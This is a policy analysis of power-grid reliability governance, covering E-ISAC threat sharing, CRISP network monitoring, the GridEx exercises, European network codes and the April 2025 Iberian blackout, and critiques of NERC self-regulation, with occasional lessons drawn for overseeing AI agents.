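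E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) lists what members should report. Cyber incidents include phishing attempts, malware and unexplained logins to remote-access systems. Physical incidents include gunfire damage, stolen safety equipment, drones near a facility and people photographing it. Members can report by email, by phone to a 24-hour watch desk, or through a secure website, and they can choose not to give their name. The center asks them to report early, even if their information is incomplete, because a minor incident at one utility may be part of a pattern.

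The center's analysts add context to a report, such as a known attacker's usual methods or a way to block them. They remove anything that identifies the company, unless it has agreed to be named, and label the result to show how widely recipients may share it. The center then posts most warnings on the website. Members' security software can also receive technical details directly, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses. For urgent threats, the center issues an "all-points bulletin" or holds a conference call, often within hours. NERC can also send a formal alert, as it did over a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

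Members sometimes recognize a threat only after the center has described it. North Korea has placed thousands of workers in remote technology jobs at North American companies, using invented identities and AI-generated video. The center circulated many of these identities, and some members then reported receiving applications that used them.

Reporting to the center does not satisfy a company's legal duties. It must still file any report that NERC's standards or other rules require.

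### The wall between the center and enforcement

A company that reports a break-in may reveal that it violated one of NERC's cybersecurity standards, which carry penalties. Members would have little reason to volunteer reports that went straight to auditors, so NERC separates the center from its enforcement work. NERC told Utility Dive in 2023 that its code of conduct bars the center's staff from passing on information about possible violations and bars compliance staff from asking for it. The two groups also use separate computer networks. According to the security consultant Tom Alrich, NERC built a physical wall through its Washington office to separate them.

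This is stricter than the arrangement for event analysis, where auditors can read companies' brief reports.

Industry members told CSC 2.0 that in-house lawyers occasionally advise utilities to withhold information from the center because it belongs to NERC, which answers to FERC. NERC replied that the separation had worked "effectively and without fail", and Alrich considers the concern overblown. But NERC's reply is about leaks and doesn't address the reports that companies never send. A lawyer may advise silence even if no leak has ever occurred, because a leak could harm the company far more than silence would. Nobody has published a count of the withheld reports, so the size of the problem is unknown.

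Moving the center out of NERC would create other problems. CSC 2.0 concludes that the center would probably lose key funding and relationships, and sees no obvious solution. Ron Fabela, an executive at a security firm, suggested to Utility Dive that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency that does not regulate utilities, could run the center. But Fabela also warned that federal agencies lag behind the private sector in this work.

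Some information still crosses the wall to the rest of NERC. Ball says general trends seen by the center can inform changes to mandatory standards. In April 2026 NERC had to reassure FERC that the center protects companies' confidences when it shares information for this purpose, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing* (2026). Sharing these trends is useful because standards based only on past violations would miss new kinds of attack. It also means a company's report can eventually contribute to a rule that binds the company.

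Putting enforcement and threat reporting for AI agents in separate organizations from the start would be easier than splitting them after they share a budget.

### Watching utilities' networks

The center manages the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) in partnership with the Department of Energy to look for attackers that utilities have missed and therefore cannot report.

Each participating company installs a device that collects data about its network traffic. Analysts at the center and the department's national laboratories search the data for signs of known attackers and for unusual activity, using government intelligence that utilities could not get elsewhere. They send alerts to the company. Participants keep ownership of their data and can ask the analysts about a finding. The center also shares what it learns, in a protected form, with members outside the program.

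Ball says the participants serve more than 90 percent of US electricity customers. They pay a fee, which burdens small utilities more. Since 2018 the Energy Department has spent about $3 million a year helping smaller cooperative and municipal utilities join. Some of these utilities supply power to important defense sites.

The program's best-known success is its early reporting on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. The group enters networks through home and small-office routers, then uses tools already installed on its victims' computers, so its activity can look like routine administration. Comparing traffic from many companies should make such a group easier to detect. CRISP began reporting on it in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA warned the public, but the group had been active since mid-2021. Ball, who was asking Congress to fund parts of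 the program, credits the early reports with helping utilities defend themselves but does not say how many intruders the utilities found or removed.

CRISP also has a technical limit because it monitors companies' information technology networks, which are separate from the operational systems that control grid equipment. It may catch an attacker who goes through those networks to reach the operational systems, but could miss one who gets in another way.

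Ball testified that no cyberattack had caused a loss of power to customers in North America. It is hard to tell from this how much the center or CRISP contributed, because utilities must also follow security standards and some foreign attackers seem to want lasting access that they can use later.

### How GridEx works

The first GridEx took place in November 2011. It has two parts, which are called distributed play and the executive tabletop.

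In distributed play, staff take part from their own workplaces for two days. The center's planners write a core scenario, and each company adapts it to its own equipment and region. Organizers then release the simulated events in sequence through messages called injects. A control room might learn from one inject that a substation has lost power, and from a later one that the phones there have stopped working. Players decide what to do, whom to call and what to report, while the real grid runs normally.

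In 2023, for example, the GridEx VII scenario combined cyber and physical attacks on substations with false stories on social media. The cyberattacks disrupted communications and reduced generating capacity, which made the other attacks harder to handle, according to ASIS International (2024), an association of security professionals. Manny Cancel, who then headed the center and had taken part in every GridEx, told the association that the exercise could be overwhelming but was realistic.

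The executive tabletop is a one-day discussion among company executives and senior officials from the United States and Canada. They consider questions that control room operators cannot settle, such as which customers should get power back first and how to run electricity markets during a long disruption. In 2023, 75 organizations took part, and the scenario had four stages.

After each exercise, NERC publishes a report with recommendations, which are only advice, like its other lessons. The executives from the 2023 session met again the following March to agree on their recommendations, and the center began writing an action plan, according to Daily Energy Insider. Some companies had already started making changes.

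### GridEx VIII

The most recent exercise took place on November 18 and 19, 2025, with the tabletop on November 20. More than 370 organizations took part, 48 percent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. SecurityWeek (2025) attributes the increase partly to new ways of participating. The number of small and medium-sized utilities taking part rose by 70 percent, and more Canadian organizations joined. Earlier GridEx reports had recommended including more of both groups.

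Participation looks less impressive over a longer period. The first exercise had 75 organizations and the 2019 exercise had more than 500, according to Security Magazine (2021). The 2025 exercise was therefore a partial recovery toward the 2019 level, unless the organizers changed how they count. Even if every participant in 2025 had been a registered entity, about four-fifths of NERC's 1,800 or more registered entities would have been absent.

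The GridEx VIII scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. It included a sporting event and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). In one part, several drones attacked a transformer station and a nuclear plant's switchyard, where the plant connects to the grid.

One of the main findings of NERC's report, published on March 2, 2026, was that utilities did not know what they could legally do about drones. According to Utility Dive, the report described a "variety of guidance" from different agencies on which laws apply and which detection equipment is legal. US aviation law treats a drone like any other aircraft, so a utility that brings one down risks a penalty. A NERC spokesperson said that utilities could deal with a drone only once it was safely on the ground, "which is often too late".

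NERC recommended that the US and Canadian governments work with the industry to identify detection equipment that utilities are allowed to use, combine their conflicting guidance and explain what help they would give during an attack. NERC has no authority to make either government do this. A US defense law signed in December, between the exercise and the report, gave state and local police more power to detect and stop dangerous drones. The law should help utilities that can reach the police in time, but it does not let utilities act on their own.

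The subject had become more urgent by then. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on February 28, and the Department of Homeland Security reportedly urged energy companies to increase their security.

### Findings that recur

Problems of communication and government coordination appear in the reports on several exercises.

| Exercise | Organizations | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
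| GridEx V, 2019 | More than 500 | Review emergency plans to allow for working with every level of government |
| GridEx VII, 2023 | More than 250 | Improve data links between control centers, find ways to keep voice and data communications working, and improve coordination between industry and federal governments |
| GridEx VIII, 2025 | More than 370 | Clarify the law on drones and the help that governments would give |

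The first row comes from NERC's *GridEx V Report Recommends Emergency Response Plan Reviews, Enhanced Cross-Sector Coordination*. Drones are a newer concern, but the uncertainty over what each agency would do is similar to the problem in 2019.

The industry has done some work to address these findings. After earlier reports called for better communications planning, the center reviewed the emergency procedures of the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group of utility chief executives that deals with the federal government in a crisis. Ball says the review produced recommendations and new tools.

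It is hard to tell from the reports whether performance has improved. The organizers write each scenario to overwhelm even well-prepared companies, so communications are likely to fail somewhere every time. The scenario and the participants also change between exercises. Repeating part of an old scenario with the same companies would give a clearer answer, though participants would remember some of it.

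### What an exercise can test

GridEx is well suited to finding problems that can do real damage, such as a wrong phone number, two agencies that each expect the other to act, or a manager who doesn't know who may order a shutdown. When ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel supplier, in May 2021, the company told the FBI, which did not inform CISA for several hours. According to CSC 2.0, neither the company nor the FBI immediately told the two agencies responsible for pipeline security. A good exercise could have exposed those gaps before the attack.

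An exercise can also show whether people can keep up. Players who receive too many simulated events ("injects") at once face pressure like that on WECC's operators in the 2011 Southwest blackout, but unlike those operators, the players know the date in advance and can bring in extra staff.

GridEx cannot show how real equipment would behave, because no real equipment takes part. If an inject reports that a line has failed and the neighboring lines have held, a planner chose that outcome. The 2023 exercise, for example, could not have revealed the voltage-dip counters that disconnected data centers in Virginia the following year. Finding such problems requires equipment tests, accurate computer models or records of real disturbances.

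Companies that run AI agents could hold more realistic exercises than utilities, which cannot cut power to a city for practice. They could connect copies of their agents in an isolated network, feed in a corrupted instruction and watch where it spread. The results would apply only to the versions tested, so the companies would have to repeat the exercise far more often than GridEx, which is held every two years.

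## ENTSO-E and the European network codes

Europe has no equivalent of NERC. The companies that run its high-voltage grids draft common rules through their association, ENTSO-E, the European Commission turns the drafts into law, and each country's regulator enforces them. A blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, tested this arrangement, including a code on emergencies that had been fully in force for just over two years.

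### Who does what

The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E) is an association of about 40 grid operators, usually one per country. Many of them own the lines they operate, as Red Eléctrica does in Spain. A 2009 EU law gave ENTSO-E the job of drafting network codes, which cover subjects such as connecting power plants, operating the grid and trading across borders.

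The Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER), an EU body in which the national regulators work together, writes guidelines for each code and reviews the draft. Since 2019 it has also been able to revise the draft itself. Representatives of the member states consider the text, and the Commission adopts it. The code then binds grid companies throughout the EU without further national law.

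National regulators enforce the network codes. In Spain, this is the job of the National Commission on Markets and Competition (CNMC). ACER cannot fine a grid company. The European Commission can act against a government that breaks EU law, but it leaves grid companies to their national regulators.

Regional coordination centres study power flows across several countries, mostly hours or a day ahead. Operators must normally follow some of the centres' results, such as cross-border capacity calculations, but the centres cannot switch a line or start a power plant. They also analyze large disturbances. The *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* from TSCNET, one of the centres, explains that the Iberian blackout was serious enough to require such an analysis.

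### One code, from draft to national plans

ACER issued its guidelines on system operation in December 2011, and ENTSO-E submitted a draft code on emergency and restoration in March 2015. ACER recommended the code within three months. The member states approved it in October 2016, and the Commission adopted it in November 2017. The stated aims of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) are to stop an incident from spreading, avoid a blackout and restore the system quickly. These are close to the aims Congress gave NERC.

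The code required each transmission operator to write two plans by December 2018. The defence plan lists the automatic actions and procedures for stopping a failure, and the restoration plan explains how to restart the grid. Operators sent the plans to their national authorities, which had to approve certain parts, such as the list of customers with priority for reconnection. Most measures had to be in place by December 2019 and the rest by December 2022.

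The code sets limits for automatic load shedding but leaves the details to each country. Normal frequency in Europe is 50 hertz. On the continental grid, the first customers must lose power at 49 hertz and the last block at 48, in at least six steps that cover about 45 percent of demand. The North American plans cover 28 to 31 percent. The code's automatic voltage measures were written mainly for voltage that falls too low, but in Spain it rose too high.

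### How the voltage rose

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in equipment but does no useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it, such as a lightly loaded high-voltage line, raises the voltage.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid swung back and forth from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Spanish and French operators followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. They reduced Spain's exports, put the direct-current link between the two countries into a fixed-power mode and reconnected lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that 11 of these lines were in Spain. The swings died down, but the lines now carried less power, so voltage rose.

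Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), an account of the expert panel's final report, describes the last minute and a half as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltage starts to climb |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
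| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

The first drop in output raised voltage because of a Spanish rule. Renewable plants had to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing:

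Q = P × tan(arccos(pf))

Q is the reactive power absorbed, P is the plant's output, and pf is its fixed power factor. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025; later updated to cover the final report) uses a power factor of 0.98, which makes Q about a fifth of P. A 500-megawatt drop in output therefore removed about 100 megavars of absorption. The disconnection of the Granada transformer removed another 165 megavars. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too.

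### Within the limits until the end

Elsewhere on the continent, operators keep the 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435, while its plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. That left a margin of at most five kilovolts, compared with 15 or 20 under a limit of 420.

The transmission side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer disconnected, which was acceptable even by the stricter standard. Near Badajoz, the last readings before the plants disconnected were between 429.9 and 434.0 kilovolts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Relays often measure voltage inside a plant or its local network, where it can be higher than on the main grid. Some owners had also set their relays to act too early. At least 10 disconnections did not meet the requirements,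 according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026).

EUR-Lex's *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration* defines an emergency as a state in which the system exceeds one or more operational security limits. Spain's main grid did not meet that definition at 12:32, 84 seconds before it collapsed, because its voltage was below 420 kilovolts and the swings had stopped.

Europe's scale for classifying incidents had a similar weakness. According to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain exceeded 110 percent of its reference value for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it recorded none in Spain, even though overvoltage caused the blackout. The earlier swings did not count either. Thresholds for reporting failures among AI agents could easily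 have the same flaw, because agents can pass on an error within seconds.

### Who should have controlled the voltage

Spain's shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the other reactors minutes earlier, when the swings made voltage dip, and had to reconnect each one by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

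Large conventional plants were supposed to adjust their reactive power continuously. Several met their target less than 75 percent of the time, and missing it had no financial consequence under Spanish rules. A plant in Andalusia that Red Eléctrica had scheduled for the whole day had also become unavailable. Red Eléctrica arranged a replacement for the night, then decided in the morning that it did not need one for the rest of the day.

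Red Eléctrica (2025) blames the blackout on generators that did not provide the required voltage control. According to Bolsamanía's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the large utilities blame Red Eléctrica for running the system that day with the year's least synchronous generation, which comes from conventional plants whose generators turn in step with the grid. Both accounts can be true, because an operator that schedules few plants for voltage control depends more on each of them, and some of these plants performed poorly.

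Before the cascade, Spain had persistent high voltage and frequent disconnections of generators and customers, which EPRI describes as a sign of a systemic problem. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel found no single cause and did not assign liability.

### Why load shedding failed and separation worked

Automatic load shedding starts when frequency falls, which happened only after overvoltage had disconnected a great deal of generation. The relays first switched off pumps at hydroelectric storage plants and then ordinary customers. Both steps worked as designed, but they reduced the load on lines that were already supplying too much reactive power. The Spanish government's 2025 investigation concluded that load shedding may even have contributed to the collapse, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused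 by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

Load shedding can disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the homes they supply, which worsens the power shortage. More inertia would not have prevented the collapse either. When the expert panel simulated a grid with more inertia, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.

The separation from France was more successful. When generators on two sides of a line fall out of step, large surges of power flow between them and can spread the disturbance. Relays on the alternating-current lines detected the loss of synchronism and opened the lines. A small area of southwestern France was briefly disturbed, but the rest of the continent was not significantly affected. But separation removed the last outside support for the frequency in Spain and Portugal. The direct-current link also kept exporting power for about three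 seconds because it was still in fixed-power mode.

Spain has few electricity links to the rest of Europe. ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, said that doubling their capacity would neither have stopped the Iberian blackout nor sped up the recovery, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*.

### Sixteen hours to restore the grid

Operators restarted the grid by bringing in power from France and Morocco and by using black-start plants to build up electrical islands inside Spain and Portugal. Several of the islands in Spain failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore these areas from neighboring ones. Small solar plants that operators could not control made the islands harder to keep stable.

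Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse. Spain's transmission grid followed at about 04:00, after some 15 and a half hours. By 07:00 Spain had reconnected 99.95 percent of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). This was fast for a blackout that affected more than 50 million people, since some parts of the United States were without power for four days after the 2003 blackout.

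The CNMC also called the recovery swift and effective, but found that nobody had tested the whole process. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that some plants in the restoration plans were unavailable when operators needed them.

The emergency code already required black-start plants to be tested at least every three years and key companies to have voice communications that work for 24 hours without outside power. Phones still failed at distribution companies and power plants during the blackout. The panel recommended more realistic tests and 24 hours of reliable communications, so part of its advice was to meet existing legal requirements properly.

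### What has changed since

In 2025 Spain amended Operating Procedure 7.4, on voltage control, so that renewable plants can help control voltage instead of keeping to a fixed power factor, which addresses one of the main causes of the blackout. Red Eléctrica has also relied more on gas plants to steady the grid, which is expensive. The regulator, the CNMC, cut the company's incentive payment for operating the system in 2025 by 84 percent, partly because of the extra gas, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The cut also reflected poor forecasts, but penalizing the operator for the cost of precautions gives it a reason to take fewer of them.

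The panel published its final report on March 20, 2026. It recommended automatic control of reactors, a 420-kilovolt limit in Spain, checks on generators' relay settings, and defence plans that respond to rapid changes in voltage. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor them. The panel had to amend two recommendations from an inquiry into a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe that had similar causes. Overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

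In October 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against Spain because its updated plan for electricity crises, due in January, was late. Spain had two months to reply, according to RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026).

Penalties against companies are still pending. The regulator, the CNMC, expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026). The first fines it has proposed are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). Only three cases are in the most serious category, and they concern Red Eléctrica's parent company, the utility Iberdrola and one other company (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026).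 The oil company Repsol has already sued Spanish power companies for €120 million (Euronews, *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout*, 2026).

### Compared with North America

| | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | ENTSO-E, whose members are transmission operators | NERC, with drafting teams and votes from ten industry segments |
| Who settles the text | The Commission, after review by ACER and the member states | NERC, subject to approval by FERC in the United States |
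| Who punishes | National regulators | Regional entities, NERC and FERC in the United States |
| Who commands in real time | National transmission operators | Reliability coordinators, over several utilities |

The Commission, unlike FERC, can change a draft or write a code itself, so an industry vote can't hold up a European code as it did some of NERC's standards. But NERC gives generators and large customers a vote, while ENTSO-E only consults them. That matters when the grid depends heavily on how power plants behave, as it did in Spain. The European approach would suit an AI body whose overseer has enough technical staff to edit the rules competently. Without that staff, the overseer would do better to let the industry write the drafts and then judge them.

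European codes also cover distribution companies and household solar panels, which are mostly outside NERC's authority. This wider coverage did not prevent the blackout, because the codes did not adequately require small solar units to stay connected during high voltage. But the EU can add such a requirement without first settling who has jurisdiction.

NERC usually makes rules faster than the EU does. The EU's emergency code took 32 months from ENTSO-E's draft to adoption, and another five years to apply in full. Even when FERC criticized NERC as too slow, NERC's standards took less than two years on average. ACER recommended changes to the EU's code on connecting generators in December 2023, and the Commission had not adopted them when the blackout happened 16 months later. National rules can change faster, as Spain's voltage procedure did, but a national change may leave the same weakness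 in other countries.

Spain has not been especially slow to seek penalties. Its first proposed fines came 19 months after the blackout, about as long as the settlement over Florida's 2008 blackout took. The case against the western coordinator took more than three years. A bigger difference is that NERC and FERC can apply the same standards across many states, while each European regulator decides how strictly to enforce a common code. The CNMC also approves Spain's operating procedures, so it is judging companies under rules it helped make. NERC has the same conflict of interest, but FERC reviews its penalties.

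The European investigation was more collaborative. The panel had 49 members from grid operators, coordination centres and regulators, and its leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected. Red Eléctrica and the CNMC were also represented. This membership gave the panel expertise and credibility across borders, but the panel had great difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies. FERC, by contrast, can compel companies to hand over evidence.

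The blackout is less informative about who should command in real time. A European coordinator with the power to give orders could not have done anything useful in the last 84 seconds. A single operator already ran Spain's whole transmission grid, so Spain did not have the divided view that hampered Ohio in 2003 and the Southwest in 2011. Outside authority might have helped that morning, when Red Eléctrica decided not to replace the Andalusian plant. A regional coordination centre could have questioned that decision but not reversed it.

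## Criticisms of self-regulation and the evidence on outages

FERC can approve or reject NERC's rules or order new ones, but it cannot rewrite them, as the European Commission can with rules that grid companies draft. Macey and colleagues consider this limit one of several reasons why self-regulation no longer suits the American grid. First and Faugust cover much of the same history but see a system that keeps adapting under firm federal oversight. Neither account settles whether mandatory standards have reduced blackouts, which is hard to measure.

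### From monopolies to competitors

Macey and colleagues accept that self-regulation could work in the electricity industry as it was for decades, when the typical American utility was a regulated monopoly that generated power, owned the lines and sold electricity to everyone in its territory. Such a utility could afford to spend on reliability because regulators let it recover the cost from customers, with a profit. It also had good reason to watch neighboring utilities, whose failures could damage its own equipment.

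Competition changed these incentives. Independent companies produced 46.9 percent of US electricity in 2022. If one of them spends money on reliability, its costs rise and the market calls on its plants less often. Responsibility has also become harder to assign. After Winter Storm Uri, gas companies, generators, line owners and government agencies blamed each other.

The industry's interests also diverged from public policy. When the article appeared in 2024, dozens of states and the federal government wanted to replace fossil fuels quickly, while many utilities on NERC's committees had a financial reason to go slowly. This part of the argument depends on who is in office, since by 2026 the Department of Energy was keeping coal plants open past their closure dates.

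Macey and colleagues think expertise is still the best argument for self-regulation. NERC's members know the equipment, and FERC has trouble hiring engineers because the industry pays more. But much of that knowledge concerns large conventional plants. NERC has less experience with rooftop solar panels, small batteries and customers who reduce their demand on request.

### Signs of bias toward incumbents

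NERC's voting rules give the large segments equal weight, so a company's influence depends partly on how many segments it can join. These were the registered voters in 2023:

| Segment | Voters |
|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 125 |
| Generators | 117 |
| Utilities that serve customers | 105 |
| Brokers, aggregators and marketers | 66 |
| Utilities that depend on others' transmission | 34 |
| Regional Transmission Organizations | 8 |
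| Regional entities and similar bodies | 7 |
| Large electricity users | 5 |
| Small electricity users | 3 |
| Government bodies | 3 |

A utility that owns plants and lines and serves customers can vote in three segments. It may also influence two more, because utilities are often powerful members of the regional organizations. An independent solar company usually votes only as a generator. Macey and colleagues conclude that the major utilities have a veto in practice. This is true only if they vote together, and NERC's board can now override them on standards that FERC has ordered. But the segments also elect the committee that decides which requests for new standards deserve a drafting team, so utilities can influence which proposals reach a vote.

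Incumbents can also benefit from rules that look neutral. In 2014 Wisconsin Electric asked NERC to certify a separate balancing authority for Michigan's Upper Peninsula. NERC approved it after checking that it would have the necessary staff, tools and procedures. Closing one of the company's coal plants would then have made the new area violate NERC's frequency standards, so two of the company's coal plants qualified for payments to stay open. Much of the cost fell on other utilities in the area, which accused the company of drawing the boundary for that purpose. Macey and colleagues don't think NERC meant to favor coal. Its review covered technical ability, and market power was a matter for FERC and the states.

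Their evidence on transmission is weaker. In some regions a utility can bypass regional planning if it needs a line to comply with a NERC standard. Local needs accounted for almost 80 percent of transmission investment in MISO's region from 2018 to 2020, and about two-thirds in PJM's. Local lines bring in less power from elsewhere, which can protect a utility's own plants from competitors. But the critics admit they cannot prove that any particular line was unnecessary, and old local equipment needs replacing regardless of NERC's requirements.

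Critics also object to the 15 percent margin of spare capacity that NERC uses in its assessments of most regions that have not set their own. A margin works best when plants fail independently, but a cold spell can disable many gas plants at once. This criticism of NERC's forecasts is sound, but it does not apply to the mandatory standards, because section 215 does not let NERC set standards for adequacy.

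Some of those forecasts depend on companies with a stake in the result. Regional entities supply the data and often draft the sections on their own regions, and NERC publishes those sections under its own name. Two reviewers check each area's data before a full subcommittee does. NERC does publish findings that incumbents might dislike. In 2026 it reported that coal and gas plants had become less dependable and that batteries had helped steady the grid's frequency.

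### Letting FERC write the standards

Macey and colleagues propose some reforms that would keep NERC in charge of drafting:

- Public representatives would hold about a third of the seats on NERC's board.
- NERC would redraw its voting segments to give newer kinds of companies a fairer share.
- A committee of federal and state officials, or the Government Accountability Office, would review NERC's performance.

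FERC could press for changes to the board and committees by threatening to withdraw NERC's certification. That threat would be hard to carry out, since FERC has no other body ready to take over.

The larger reforms would need an act of Congress. One would relax the "due weight" rule and let FERC request specific amendments to a proposed standard. Another would have FERC's reliability office propose standards, with NERC as an adviser. The most ambitious would make FERC a "Reliability Fed", named after the US central bank. FERC would write the standards itself and control transmission planning, the location of new lines, and whether each region has enough capacity.

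Giving FERC the power to amend standards would change less than it seems to, because FERC's directives are already detailed. First and Faugust count more than sixty in the 2023 order on inverters. The power would mainly save time, because FERC could correct a sentence without another round of drafting and voting.

Moving the drafting to FERC would create larger problems. FERC would need more engineers, companies might challenge its rules in court, and NERC's members might be less willing to help. Canadian provinces, which use NERC's standards but do not accept US jurisdiction, would need new agreements. Macey and colleagues acknowledge these problems but think the benefits outweigh them.

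Having FERC write the reliability standards would also expose them to political influence, because presidents appoint its commissioners. In 2017 the Department of Energy asked FERC to guarantee the income of coal and nuclear plants, and mentioned NERC documents 161 times in support. FERC declined, but a different commission might have agreed. If that commission also wrote the reliability standards, it could have built a preference for those plants into them.

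### The case for the present system

First and Faugust, who give their own views and not FERC's, trace much of the tension between FERC, NERC and the industry to section 215, which gives all three a role in each standard. They also describe changes in NERC's methods. In 2023 it dropped the requirement to keep its accreditation from the American National Standards Institute, which gave it more freedom to use faster procedures. In January 2025 its board overrode the ballot for the second time, on a cold-weather standard. A review that began in 2017 also led NERC to retire 70 requirements that did little for reliability.

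After the 2011 freeze in the Southwest, NERC started work on a cold-weather standard. In 2013 one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority, and NERC ended the project. First and Faugust call this perhaps "one of the most regrettable missteps" in NERC's record. The episode counts against the claim that industry experts know best which risks matter. But FERC had the power to order a standard and did not use it, so letting FERC write the standard itself might not have helped.

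NERC has defended itself largely by citing its expertise. During the 2010 dispute, its representatives told FERC that NERC was the expert on achieving reliability. Jim Robb, its chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that conventional plants were retiring at an unprecedented rate and that the change was not orderly. Macey and colleagues interpret such warnings as a defense of fossil fuels. But Robb also said that new resources must supply the flexibility and voltage support that the old plants had provided, which is close to what Macey and colleagues argue.

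NERC's recent work on data centers and inverters weakens the criticism that it cannot keep up, but in both cases it was working to a FERC deadline. The deadlines support the critics' view that public authority drives much of the progress, but they also show that FERC can press NERC to act without taking over the drafting.

### Large blackouts before 2007

Hines, Apt and Talukdar, in *Large Blackouts in North America*, studied NERC's records for 1984 to 2006, when its standards were still voluntary. They focused on blackouts that affected at least 300 megawatts of demand or 50,000 customers, which companies had to report to the Department of Energy. To allow for growth in demand, they converted each blackout to its equivalent in the year 2000:

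S₂₀₀₀ = S × D₂₀₀₀ / D

S is the size of the blackout in megawatts, D is US electricity demand in the year it happened, and D₂₀₀₀ is demand in 2000. A 300-megawatt blackout in 1984 counts as 498 megawatts, and one in 2006 as 279.

This adjustment made a decline in the frequency of blackouts easier to find, but they found none, even after excluding blackouts caused by hurricanes, ice storms, tornadoes and earthquakes. Most of their tests pointed to an increase. They did not conclude that blackouts had become more frequent, because the records were imperfect and utilities might have been reporting more of the blackouts that occurred.

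The events in the records made up only about 4 percent of the power interruptions US customers experienced. Most of the others begin on local lines, which NERC does not regulate. Macey and colleagues write that the United States has the least reliable electricity of any developed country, but even if they are right, that is weak evidence about NERC.

### Rare events and unstable averages

Very large blackouts are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would predict. Hines and colleagues found that the sizes of blackouts above about 1,000 megawatts follow a power law:

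P = (1,012 / x)^1.2

In this group, blackouts of at least 2x megawatts are only about 2.3 times rarer than blackouts of at least x megawatts. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail. A few huge blackouts can dominate the total, so a single one can outweigh years of improvement.

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, measured the problem for the Western Interconnection. It had about five blackouts a year of more than 100 megawatts. Their average size was about 1,500 megawatts, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 4,500. The typical error in an average taken over y years is therefore:

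E = 4,500 / √(5y)

The error in the average is about 2,000 megawatts with one year of data and 640 megawatts with ten. In simulations, a ten-year average came within 500 megawatts of the true figure only slightly more than half the time. An accurate estimate would require several decades of data, so comparing the ten years before 2007 with the ten years after could easily give the wrong answer about the standards' effect.

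Counting only the largest blackouts does not solve the problem. Carreras and colleagues estimate that the West has one of more than 10,000 megawatts about every 11 years. If these blackouts occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none in t years is:

P₀ = e^(−t / 11)

If the standards had no effect, the chance of having no huge blackout in the 19 years after they became binding would be about 18 percent. If they had halved the rate of such blackouts, the chance would be about 42 percent. A long period without a huge blackout is somewhat more likely if the standards work, but it could easily happen even if they do nothing.

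### The record since 2007

In 2016, NERC found that its measure of transmission-related events in which customers lost power, excluding weather, was "considered to be improving", according to Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* The article also cites a notable fall in lost demand since 2003. But 2003 is a poor starting point, because almost any later year looks good beside it. Excluding weather also removes many of the worst events. According to Macey and colleagues, severe or unusual weather caused at least eight of the ten most severe disruptions between 2009 and 2014.

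Steve Huntoon, an energy lawyer who has represented several large power companies, argues in the trade magazine *Public Utilities Fortnightly* that mandatory standards have had "little measurable impact on reliability". He contends that they can prevent or shorten relatively few outages and that the reduction in lost power has been worth little. He would start with the causes of outages and adopt only rules whose benefits exceed their costs.

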